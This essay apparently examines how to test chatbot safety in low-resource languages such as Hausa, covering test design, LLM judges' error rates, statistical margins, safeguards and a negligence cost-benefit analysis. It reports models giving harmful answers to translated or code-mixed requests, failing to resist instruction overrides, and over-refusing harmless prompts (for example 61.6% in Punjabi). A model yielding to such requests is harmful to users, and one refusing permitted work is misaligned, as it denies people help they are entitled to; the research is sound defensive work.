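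*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this a clear though nonbinding requirement to evaluate models in many languages, and credits years of advocacy by language researchers. Getting competing companies to agree publicly that English tests are not enough is an achievement. But the ministry's wording concerns effectiveness, so a company could keep this promise by publishing more exam scores, which do not measure safety.

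There are some signs that signatories are keeping their commitments. Anthropic's table of scores in 14 languages now includes models released in November 2026, and OpenAI has published figures on which languages are gaining users. But Anthropic was already publishing such scores before the summit, so these publications are weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. Better evidence would be a signatory's safety results in a language it had not tested before February, with enough detail for outsiders to repeat the test.

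### Duties that no rule yet imposes

None of these laws or commitments would require the companies behind the mother's chatbot to do any of the following:

- Test whether the model gives safe answers in a language that many people use but the developer does not list.
- State whether "supported" means that the developer has safety-trained the model in that language, or only that the model can write it.
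- Tell users, in the conversation and in their own language, that nobody has tested the model's safety in it.
- Recognise a medical emergency in an unlisted language and direct the user to help that exists nearby.

The AI Act and the American laws also would not normally protect someone using a Nigerian firm's chatbot in Nigeria. However, a developer that improved its model to comply with these laws might release the same version everywhere.

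The second duty looks easiest to add, since California already requires a list of supported languages and could define "supported". But if developers had to test every language they listed and faced no consequences for leaving one out, some would shorten their lists. A definition would work better alongside a minimum duty for heavily used languages that are not on the list.

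## Testing safety in a language the developer does not support

A developer can test its model's safety in an unlisted language even though no law yet requires it, and an auditor can ask to see the results. The main result is the safety gap, which is the difference between a model's rate of unsafe answers in one language and its rate in English. For Hausa, the test could go like this:

1. Choose harms that ordinary Hausa speakers are likely to meet, such as a missed emergency or a wrong dose.
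2. Write prompts (the messages sent to the model) with native speakers, or adapt English ones with their help.
3. Send each prompt several times, because a model can answer the same message differently.
4. Grade every answer.
5. Ask native speakers to regrade a sample, to find out how often the grader is wrong.
6. Run the same prompts in English and compare the two rates, with a margin of error.

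The developer can publish the rates and the design while keeping private any prompt that reliably produces dangerous answers.

Testing safety in an unsupported language need not cost much. For *TukaBench*, a safety test for seven African languages, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) paid native speakers $0.50 to translate or correct a prompt and $0.20 to grade an answer. At those rates, translating 300 prompts and having three people grade each of three answers per prompt would cost $690 per language. That excludes management, a clinician's time for the medical answers and support for graders who have to read disturbing material.

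### Choosing the harms and writing the prompts

Most published safety tests consist of requests for help with something harmful, such as fraud or violence. A test meant to protect people like the mother in the example needs to include ordinary questions where a bad answer could hurt someone, as well as harmless questions to check whether the model refuses too often.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers part of this range with 500 English prompts that native speakers translated into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Odia and Nepali. The set has 125 harmless questions, such as what the capital of Kerala is, and 45 prompts about health misinformation, such as whether garlic can cure cancer. Many of the others concern caste, religion or politics.

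Translation can make a safety test prompt unintelligible or harmless. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues asked native speakers to check the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail, a widely used set of 315 prompts. The speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible. One had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which a model could helpfully answer without doing anything wrong. A model used to rate the English originals judged 45 of the 315 to be harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

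A correctly translated test prompt can still be unsuitable for the place where it is used. For the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada translated more than 6,000 prompts, in sets of up to 699 per language. The prompts covered privacy, copyright, violent crime, other crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything there.

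Akinode and colleagues adapted prompts to African settings before translating them. For example, a request about cheating in online exams became one about Uganda's national school exams. On 100 directly translated prompts, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% in English and 8% in Hausa. On the adapted versions, the rates were 23% in English and 21% in Hausa. The English comparison therefore has to use the adapted prompts too. A developer that compared adapted Hausa prompts with the original English ones would report a gap of 18 points, even though GPT-4o gave harmful answers to the adapted prompts at about the same rate in both languages.

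### Grading more than refusals

Many tests sort answers to harmful requests into refusals and everything else. Akinode and colleagues added a third label for answers that neither refuse nor help, usually because the model seems not to have understood. They used it on 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, with these average results:

| Answer to a harmful request | English | Six African languages |
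|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16% | 17% |
| Refusal | 78% | 63% |
| Off-target | 6% | 20% |

The gap between English and the African languages is about 1 point if off-target answers count as safe and about 15 points if they count as failures. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, likewise attributes much of the apparent safety in poorly understood languages to models failing to engage with the request.

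An off-target reply to someone who wants to commit fraud does no harm, but this protection may disappear as models improve. On one set of Amharic prompts, the share of off-target answers fell from 50% with Grok-3 to 27% with the newer Grok-4.3, while the share of harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Off-target replies also already fail people who need help, such as a parent with a sick child.

Counting refusals also doesn't detect wrong medical facts, such as the chloroquine recommendation in the mother's example. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, grades safety, helpfulness and language quality separately, and marks answers down for switching to English unnecessarily. For medical questions, a developer would also need to grade correctness against national guidelines, as Oladimeji and colleagues did, preferably with a clinician doing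 the grading.

Crisis referrals need a separate check, since a reply can be harmless and still lack a phone number that works where the user lives. The prompt should make the user's location clear, or the test should specify it, so that the grader can check the number.

Models can refuse a large share of harmless requests. In *IndicSafe*, Mistral 7B, an old and small open-weight model, refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. A developer could eliminate harmful answers in Punjabi by making the model refuse every Punjabi prompt, but Punjabi speakers could then not use it in their language. Models may also fail harmless requests without refusing them. When Akinode and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, 12% of its English answers and 42% of its Hausa answers were off-target.

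Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude expresses different values in different languages. Answers to the same question in two languages could therefore both pass a safety test and still influence people differently.

### Letting a model grade the answers

A large test produces more answers than people can read, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge may be weak in the same languages as the model it grades.

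The joint exercise compared an LLM judge with human graders in each of its ten languages. They disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four languages they disagreed on no more than 5%. They disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge treated the warning as enough. Japanese and Mandarin have plenty of digital text, so a developer can't assume a judge is reliable in every major language.

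Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label answers to 50 prompts in each of six African languages. GPT-4.1, the study's automated judge, matched the speakers' majority label 80% of the time in Swahili, 70% in Hausa and 57% in Amharic. The speakers labelled 34% of GPT-5.2's Hausa answers harmful, while the judge labelled 4% to 10% of the model's answers harmful on the three full sets of Hausa prompts. If the 50 prompts were representative, as the researchers describe them, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the judge missed many harmful answers or the speakers applied a stricter standard.

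Some judging models fail to grade the answers. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers several African languages, up to 70% of the judgments on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked because of the judging models' own safeguards. A developer that leaves out ungraded answers may be leaving out the worst ones, so an auditor should ask how many there are.

LLM judges can also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that marked a Hindi answer unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them. The judge was generally better at recognising what an answer contained than at noticing what it left out. A judge with this weakness could overlook a missing crisis line.

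A developer can correct for a judge's mistakes if it knows how common they are. Suppose a judge catches 60% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and 50 of 1,000 Hausa answers are really unsafe. The judge catches 30 of those and flags about 10 of the 950 safe answers, so the observed rate is 4% although the true rate is 5%. To work backwards from the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate − share of safe answers flagged) ÷ (share of unsafe answers caught − share of safe answers flagged)

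Here that is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or about 5.1%.

An error of one point can reverse a comparison. If the same judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in English, a true rate of 5% will show up as about 5.5%. The model would then look safer in Hausa than in English, although equally unsafe in both.

A catch rate of 60% is realistic. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri audited 400 answers and found 33 unsafe ones that their judge, GPT-4o, had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe. In the full study, the judge labelled 18.7% of answers unsafe. At that rate, it would have flagged about 75 of the audited answers, including about 60 that were unsafe. It would therefore have caught about 60 of the 93 unsafe answers, or just under two-thirds. Its agreement with human graders ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

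Researchers often don't check LLM judges against human labels in the languages that need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges for several languages at once or for low-resource ones. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but in some papers that language was English. Another eight reported no check. A developer that relies on a judge for Hausa should be able to show that it compared the judge's labels with those of Hausa speakers. A random sample of 300 answers may be too small to estimate how many unsafe answers the judge misses, because if 5% of answers are unsafe, the sample would contain only about 15 of them.

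### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 medical prompts in Hausa and finds no unsafe answers. If the true rate of unsafe answers were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore rule out rates much above 1% with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 1%, which would mean 1,000 unsafe answers for every 100,000 questions. At the same level of confidence, the highest rate compatible with finding no unsafe answers is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, or about 6% for a test of 50 prompts.

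Comparing two languages adds the uncertainty of both. If 6 of 300 English answers and 18 of 300 Hausa answers are unsafe, the rates are 2% and 6% and the gap is 4 points. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance if the developer repeated the test with new prompts, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 300 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the results are worse in Hausa, but can't tell whether the difference is trivial or serious. Halving the interval would take four times as many prompts. Because the prompts are the same in both languages, the developer could also compare the answers pair by pair, which usually gives a somewhat narrower interval.

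A developer that runs each of 300 prompts ten times gets 3,000 answers but still tests only 300 situations, so it should not calculate the margin of error as if it had 3,000 separate prompts. Repetition can still reveal failures that some users would encounter but a single try might miss, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Zhang and colleagues found that these answers varied more in low-resource languages than in English.

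### What the larger tests found

The joint exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old. Human graders accepted an answer if it was safe and relevant. On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, especially outside English. Both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

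One of the two models in the exercise officially supported only English, while the other supported several of the languages tested. The published results identify the models only as A and B, so readers cannot use the comparison to help judge whether official support makes a model safer. Most of the results also come from a single run in each language.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri collected 60,000 answers from ten models. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to 49.5% for Qwen 1.5, a small model from Alibaba. A model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time, which is the finding they emphasise most.

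The 12.8% figure sounds worse than it is because all 12 labels had to match. If each language independently had an 84% chance of getting a prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The judge's instructions counted an appropriate refusal as "safe" but offered a separate "refusal" label, so two similar refusals could count as a disagreement. The researchers also cut answers off at 200 tokens. One Kannada answer was labelled ambiguous partly because it was incomplete, and this may have happened more often in scripts that need more tokens per word. The study is good evidence that models behave inconsistently across these languages, but the 12.8% does not measure how often answers were dangerous.

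*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* examines the internal activity of small open-weight models rather than their outputs. The researchers subtracted a model's average activity on safe English prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gave them a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. They then measured how much of this English signal appeared when the model processed harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share was usually less than 10%, and for Hausa it was never above 1% in Mistral, Llama or Qwen2.5. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

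These results help explain how safety training could fail in Hausa, but they don't establish a safety gap. A model might detect harm in Hausa through some other internal pattern, and the analysis doesn't measure how often the models gave unsafe answers.

Akinode and colleagues report the most useful behavioural results for Hausa. On their 100 directly translated harmful prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% in English and 34% in Hausa. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger and newer model from the same developer, gave harmful answers to 2% in English and 3% in Hausa. An auditor who knew only that a chatbot ran on "Claude" could not tell which of these gaps applied.

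### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A higher failure rate in Thai than in English could have several causes. The model may be poorly trained in Thai, Thai may be hard for every model, or some of the prompts may have changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to distinguish able students from easy questions. Here each model is a student, each prompt is a question and a safe answer earns the mark. The chance of a safe answer is

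P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and larger numbers approach 100%. The other symbols are:

- θ: how safe the model is in general, with English as the reference
- δ: how much safer or less safe this particular model is in this language
- β: how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
- γ: how much harder the language is for all models
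- τ: how much harder this prompt is in this language than everything else would predict
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

Suppose α is 1, the model's general safety is 4 and a prompt's difficulty is 1. In English the other terms are zero, so the total is 3 and the chance of a safe answer is about 95%. In Thai, suppose γ is 0.3, τ is 0.9 and δ is −0.2. The total falls to 1.6 and the chance of a safe answer to 83%. Most of the drop comes from τ, so the developer should check the prompt's Thai wording before retraining the model. If most of the drop had come from δ, the more likely problem would be this model's training in Thai.

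The method can separate these effects because many models answer the same prompts in the same languages. If nearly all of them fail a prompt only in Thai, the estimate of τ rises. If a single model fails many Thai prompts, its δ falls. To keep the scale comparable, the researchers relied on 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages.

One study tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for how randomly it chooses words, on MultiJail in ten languages. Each configuration answered the 3,150 original and translated prompts ten times, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. Unsafe rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Surprisingly, 22 configurations were less safe in English than in the low-resource languages. Across all the Grok configurations, for instance, the unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

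Most of the 22 configurations that did worst in English are the same few models at different settings, so the count overstates how widespread the pattern was. The 22 are all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. When the researchers repeated the test with a different set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but this time 8 were from Grok and 8 were from GPT. The reversal is therefore probably real, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

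Measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Prompts about theft and weapons had larger language-specific effects than prompts about more abstract harms such as discrimination.

### Why the studies disagree

Recent models differ so much in their safety in low-resource languages that no single pattern fits them all. A study with many Grok models and a study with many small open-weight models could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. The usual view is that models are less safe in low-resource languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe a consistent body of research supporting it. This includes an early test in which harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones, though that model is long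 out of date.

Zhang and colleagues tested three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, each with tens of millions of speakers or more, but not Hausa, Yoruba or Twi. Of the Latin-script African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested, models generally did best in Swahili, so a result for Swahili may be too optimistic for Yoruba.

Off-target answers could explain the reversal, since a model that doesn't understand a harmful request will look safe. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found that only 2.2% of answers showed incomprehension, too few to explain it. Akinode and colleagues, however, labelled 10% to 23% of Grok's answers in African languages off-target. The difference may come from the languages, from how each team defined the category, or from the judges. Zhang and colleagues used a small, cheap model for this check, and native speakers validated their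 main judge only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For Swahili and Javanese, the researchers relied on Google Translate.

A developer therefore can't settle the question for Hausa by citing an average from any of these studies, and a regulator can't assume that Hausa is less safe. Both would need results for the specific model, with off-target answers counted separately and native speakers checking the grades.

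### What system cards report

The natural place to publish such results is the system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes tests on harmful requests, child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. A separate section on multilingual performance covers three exam-style tests: Global-MMLU, MILU (which covers Indian languages), and INCLUDE (which uses questions from local exams in many countries). Anthropic also states in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

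Exam scores do not measure safety, so developers should list the languages covered by each safety result, ideally with a rate for each language. They should do the same for refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of excessive refusal among recent models, but an overall rate can be low even when the rate is high in a language that makes up a small part of the test.

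Outside researchers can supply some of the missing detail. Akinode and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 gave harmful answers to 9% of harmful requests in English and 11% in six African languages, while off-target answers rose from 7% to 26%. Hausa speakers deciding whether to rely on the model would need figures like these for Hausa alone.

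## Deciding which safeguards are owed, and to whom

If a test shows that a chatbot misses more emergencies in Hausa than in English, the developer still has to decide what to do. It has roughly six options, which it can combine.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | Main cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the language | Every bad answer in it | Little money | Users lose the good answers too |
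| Warn in the user's language | Misplaced trust, if users act on the warning | A checked translation | Users may stop noticing it |
| Translate into English for safety checks | Harm that an English filter can recognise | Computing and delay for every message | Translation errors hide some harm and cause needless refusals |
| Restrict only high-stakes subjects | Wrong doses and similar mistakes | A program that recognises the subject in that language | People with no doctor lose the help they need most |
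| Add local crisis resources | Delay in reaching help | Keeping details current in every country | An outdated number wastes time |
| Extend safety training | Failures in the model itself | Data, computing and native speakers | Less useful answers or weaker general ability |

### Blocking the language

Apple's Foundation Models tools, which let iPhone apps use a language model that runs on the phone, block unsupported languages. In *Erorr*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer kept getting the message "An unsupported language or locale was used". An Apple engineer replied that the tools support the same languages as Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. An error like this is clearer than a line in a model card because a programmer cannot overlook it and the app can respond by showing the user something helpful.

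The block also affects prompts in supported languages. In another thread, *Apple Intelligence language*, a developer reports that when a phone's menus are in Catalan, the app cannot use Apple's model even for prompts in English or Spanish. The developer sends those prompts to cloud services instead, so users lose the privacy of a model on their own phone. The person who started the thread had switched a phone from Spanish to Catalan and asked a question in Catalan. The model gave a relevant answer, and then the phone disabled the feature. An undated complaint, *Foundation Models unavailable for millions of users due to device language restriction*, lists Dutch, Polish and Greek among the excluded languages, though Apple may have added some since.

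These are individual reports, and some of the behaviour may be a bug. They still show that a block on one model can lead people to switch to another, which may be safer or less safe. With an open-weight model, a deployer can also remove the block.

### Warnings, instructions and local help

A warning is easy to add, but readers may ignore it, as some doctors ignored terbutaline's label. A list of danger signs that mean a child should go to a clinic immediately is more useful to a parent than a warning that the chatbot may be wrong.

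A developer can also give the model better instructions. On Claude.ai, the model receives a set of written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results with and without this prompt. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout 69% of the time without the prompt and 90% with it, each with a margin of error of 9 points. Across all subjects, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. Anthropic credits the prompt with improving the responses, but the two set-ups also differ in how often the model reasons before answering, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

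Such instructions take little time to write, but a firm that builds on the bare model has to write its own. The results also don't cover Hausa. Anthropic ran its single-message tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and published one combined rate for all seven.

Anthropic's prompt directs people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders because an earlier American helpline has closed. Keeping helpline details current in dozens of countries would require a maintained directory, which a specialist such as ThroughLine could supply to many companies.

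A developer could also restrict only the riskiest subjects and leave recipes and homework alone. It would need a program that recognises a medical question in Hausa, which is easier than answering one correctly. Even on medical questions, the chatbot could withhold only drug names and doses and still list danger signs. The mother in the example would then not have read about chloroquine but would still have learned that her child needed urgent care.

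### Checking messages in English

A developer with a good English filter can translate each message into English and run the filter on the translation. Researchers at Meta and two universities tested this on abusive comments in *Translate, then Detect* (2025). Most languages have no filter trained on similar comments in that language. In such cases, the best combination of translator and English filter beat the best filter run on the original text in 13 of 16 languages. Where a filter trained on similar comments did exist, translation won in only 3 of 7.

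Translation helped less in languages with less text on the web, where developers need it most. Some general-purpose models also refused to translate abusive comments. Further training in translation reduced the refusals but could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) adds that a translation can lose the harmful intent a filter is meant to detect.

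Another approach is to train one filter to read many languages directly. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, grouped 100 languages by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained a filter on one or two languages from each group, 13 in all. They also tested it on languages it was not trained on, including Hausa. With about half a billion parameters, the filter is small enough for many phones. Bansal and Mishra work for Repello AI, a security company. Outside English, they used machine-translated test prompts, so the results reveal little about slang, misspellings or mixed languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a filter can do well in English but much worse in languages it was not trained on. The paper reports missed harm and needless refusals separately, and developers should demand the same for any filter.

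None of these filters would have helped the mother much, because they screen for abuse and dangerous requests and would not catch a polite answer that recommends the wrong drug.

### How far safety training carries

Safety training changes the model itself, whereas filters operate outside it. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier study in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones. Most of the studies that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed attribute the difference to pretraining data, which contains little text in low-resource languages.

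Corrections made in one language can also fail to carry over to others. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise several studies they carried out with others. In one, researchers corrected facts inside models in English, and the corrections often failed to appear in Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer that fixed its model's malaria advice in English could therefore leave the old advice in place for Hausa speakers. In another study, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% when they mixed languages, as many people do in ordinary conversation.

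Banerjee and colleagues favour small repairs over full retraining. Their method finds the attention heads (parts of a model that determine how strongly each word influences the others) that contribute most to harmful output in a given language, and adjusts only those. Changing about 3% of the parameters improved safety in all ten languages tested while preserving general ability. The ten included Bengali, Swahili and Javanese but not Hausa.

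In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate another copy of itself. The teacher copy receives a harmful request in both English and another language, such as Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student copy receives only the Bengali request. Training adjusts the student until its choice of each next word resembles the teacher's. The requests must be translated, but nobody has to write sample answers in any language.

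In one study, researchers trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe or unusable answers to harmful Swahili requests fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, although the training included no Swahili. The Chinese model Qwen3-8B improved much less, from 94.9% to 63.8% at best. Only 6.7% of its answers were still unsafe. The other failures were unusable text, which safety training cannot fix in a model that barely writes the language.

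Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating sample answers at $450 to $1,200 for the main competing training methods and at nothing for their own. These figures exclude computing, native speakers and testing, and the models are small, so a developer's total cost would be far higher. But given these figures, a large company would struggle to argue that it can't afford the data itself.

Careless safety training can damage a model. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers cut Llama 3 8B's score on a multilingual exam from 48.2% to 17.7%, worse than guessing among four options. One standard method raised the model's Swahili failure rate to 77.5%. The self-teaching method left the exam score almost unchanged, but an exam does not test whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

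Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for that kind of loss. They copied four open-weight models and removed the refusal mechanism from each copy. Both versions then answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and an LLM judge chose the more helpful answer. In three of the models, safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English. On the most borderline questions, refusals explained most of the loss. On the rest, the safety-trained models usually answered, but with less practical detail.

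The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, showed the reverse, with English users losing the most, apparently because its safety training had less effect outside English. Yoon and colleagues checked their method by training two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with 20,000 English safety examples and one without. English users again lost the most. This supports the method, but it reproduces the exception and not the main finding, which still depends on the altered copies.

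Meta invites deployers to fine-tune its models for new languages, but Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which teaching a model a new language weakened its safety even though the training text was harmless. Anyone who adds Hausa to a model should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, in both Hausa and English.

Research on refusals is encouraging, since training a model to refuse in some languages can also make it refuse in others. There is much less evidence on whether a model that learns to recognise a sick child's danger signs in one language can recognise them in another.

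### The Learned Hand test

Knowing that a safeguard works does not settle whether a developer owes it to anyone. American negligence law has a well-known way of thinking about this, named after Learned Hand, a federal judge. In 1947 Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. He compared three quantities: the burden of taking the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

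B < P × L

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard during working hours. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so in practice the test compares the cost of a precaution with the part of the expected harm it would prevent. Juries usually hear about "reasonable care" rather than the formula, but the formula clarifies which facts matter. It also resembles the Restatement (Third)'s test for a defective design.

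### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a chatbot has 200,000 users who write in Hausa, and each has two high-stakes conversations a year, such as asking about a child's fever. The chatbot fails in 1 percentage point more of these conversations than it does in English. One failure in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, which costs $500,000. The extra harm expected each year is

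200,000 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.001 × $500,000 = $2,000,000

That is 4,000 extra failures and four serious injuries a year, or $10 of expected harm per user.

A programme of safety training and testing costs $150,000 a year and halves the extra harm, preventing $1 million of it, so the developer owes the programme under Hand's test. It would be worth its cost for any group of more than 30,000 users, because it prevents $5 of harm per user. A warning in Hausa costs $10,000 a year and prevents a fifth of the extra harm, or $2 per user, so it is worth its cost for groups of more than 5,000 users.

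Hand's test applies to each further precaution in turn, so a developer cannot stop at the warning just because it is better value. After the warning, $8 of expected harm per user remains. If the programme halves that, it prevents $4 of harm per user, and the total exceeds the programme's cost above 37,500 users. A developer with 200,000 users therefore owes both the warning and the programme.

The example counts only failures that would not have happened in English. The difference would not matter to an injured child's family, and a precaution that also prevents failures that happen in English is worth more than these figures suggest.

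### What the formula gets wrong

The injury rate is the least reliable number, because a developer can measure how often its model fails but rarely learns what people did after reading the answer. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, every threshold will be off by the same factor.

| Serious injuries | Extra harm a year for 200,000 users | Users needed to justify the programme | Users needed to justify the warning |
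|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 failures | $20 million | 3,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 failures | $2 million | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 failures | $200,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |

Hand recognised this difficulty in a case two years later, writing that only the cost of care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. A developer can partly avoid the problem by calculating how high the rate of serious injury must be for a safeguard to be worth its cost. With 200,000 users, the programme is worth its cost if more than about one failure in 6,700 causes a serious injury. Doctors who treat children in Kano could not give an exact rate, but they might agree on whether it is above or below that. The warning is justified in every row of the table, so for a group this large the developer need not settle the rate before providing it.

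Valuing injuries by what courts award raises a moral problem, because courts often base compensation partly on lost earnings, which are lower in poor countries. If an injury in northern Nigeria were valued at $50,000, the programme would need 300,000 users to justify its cost, although the child would be just as badly hurt. A developer can instead use the same value everywhere when it decides on precautions.

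The formula also favours large groups. In a language with 3,000 users, the extra harm is $30,000 a year. The warning would prevent $6,000 of it for $10,000, so the developer would owe these users neither safeguard, although each of them runs the same risk as a Hausa speaker. Part of this result comes from looking at one language at a time. A hundred such languages together have 300,000 users and $3 million of expected harm. If each translation of the warning after the first costs $1,000, the threshold for owing it falls to 500 users. Training that spreads to new languages, as it did to Swahili in Llama 3, also looks much better value when the developer counts everyone it reaches.

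### Whether refusing to answer is a harm

A developer that applies the formula only to its own legal costs may decide to block small languages. A language with three thousand users brings in little revenue, and one injury could lead to a lawsuit. Blocking the language prevents lawsuits over bad answers, and companies are seldom liable for declining to serve people.

This calculation leaves out a cost to users. In the invented example, extra failures cost each user $10 a year on average, so a block makes users worse off overall if the chatbot's help is worth more than $10 a year to the average user. Ordinary help with school, farming or official letters could easily be worth more than that. But the average doesn't show who gets hurt, because a child may suffer the injury while an adult benefits from the recipes.

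Blocking a language can also keep the model from improving in it. A developer that turns away every Catalan message collects no Catalan conversations, complaints or evidence of demand. It can then cite the apparently low demand as a reason not to invest.

There are good arguments for blocking languages a model does not support. No company has a general duty to offer a chatbot in every language, just as a doctor who speaks no Hausa is not negligent for failing to practise in it. A confident wrong answer can also be worse than none. If the mother would otherwise have walked to a clinic, a block would have protected her child. And a model that is wrong about most things in a language is of little use to people who speak it.

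Whether blocking a chatbot in a language helps depends on what people would do without it and how good the rest of its answers are. The case for blocking is strongest before launch, when nobody relies on the product, and for models that do badly at everything in the language. It is much weaker when a narrower restriction would stop the dangerous answers. Even a justified block can include a fixed message in the user's language that lists emergency signs, so that users who get no answer still learn when to seek help.

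### A minimum for everyone

Perhaps some protections should not depend on the number of users. Building rules require a fire exit in a village hall as well as in a stadium, although far fewer people would use it. The argument for a similar minimum here is that a speaker of a small language faces the same risk as a speaker of a large one, is no better able to detect a wrong answer, and probably has fewer other sources to check it against. The developer or deployer also chose to leave the language enabled.

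The minimum need only cover languages that a model writes well enough for people to trust its answers, since few people will follow medical advice from a model that produces gibberish. That list is much shorter than 7,000 languages, which answers the objection that no company can prepare checked messages in that many.

When the budget is fixed, money for a language with 500 speakers could prevent more injuries if spent on Hausa instead, which is a good reason to keep the minimum safeguards small. An emergency message and a restriction on doses would cost far less than full testing in each language. Beyond that minimum, the developer can use Hand's formula to decide where more money would prevent the most harm.

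The most practical worry is that developers will respond to any minimum requirement by blocking more languages. A rule could reduce this incentive by requiring the emergency message even in blocked languages, since blocking would then save the company little. The company could still withdraw from a country altogether, and a rule about chatbot safety could not do much to prevent that.

### Three tiers of coverage

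The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, has suggested a way to divide the work. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published in July, proposes three tiers of languages:

1. High-priority languages get full coverage. Developers choose them by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
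2. Additional languages get basic coverage.
3. Low-resource languages get a minimum safety floor and some targeted research.

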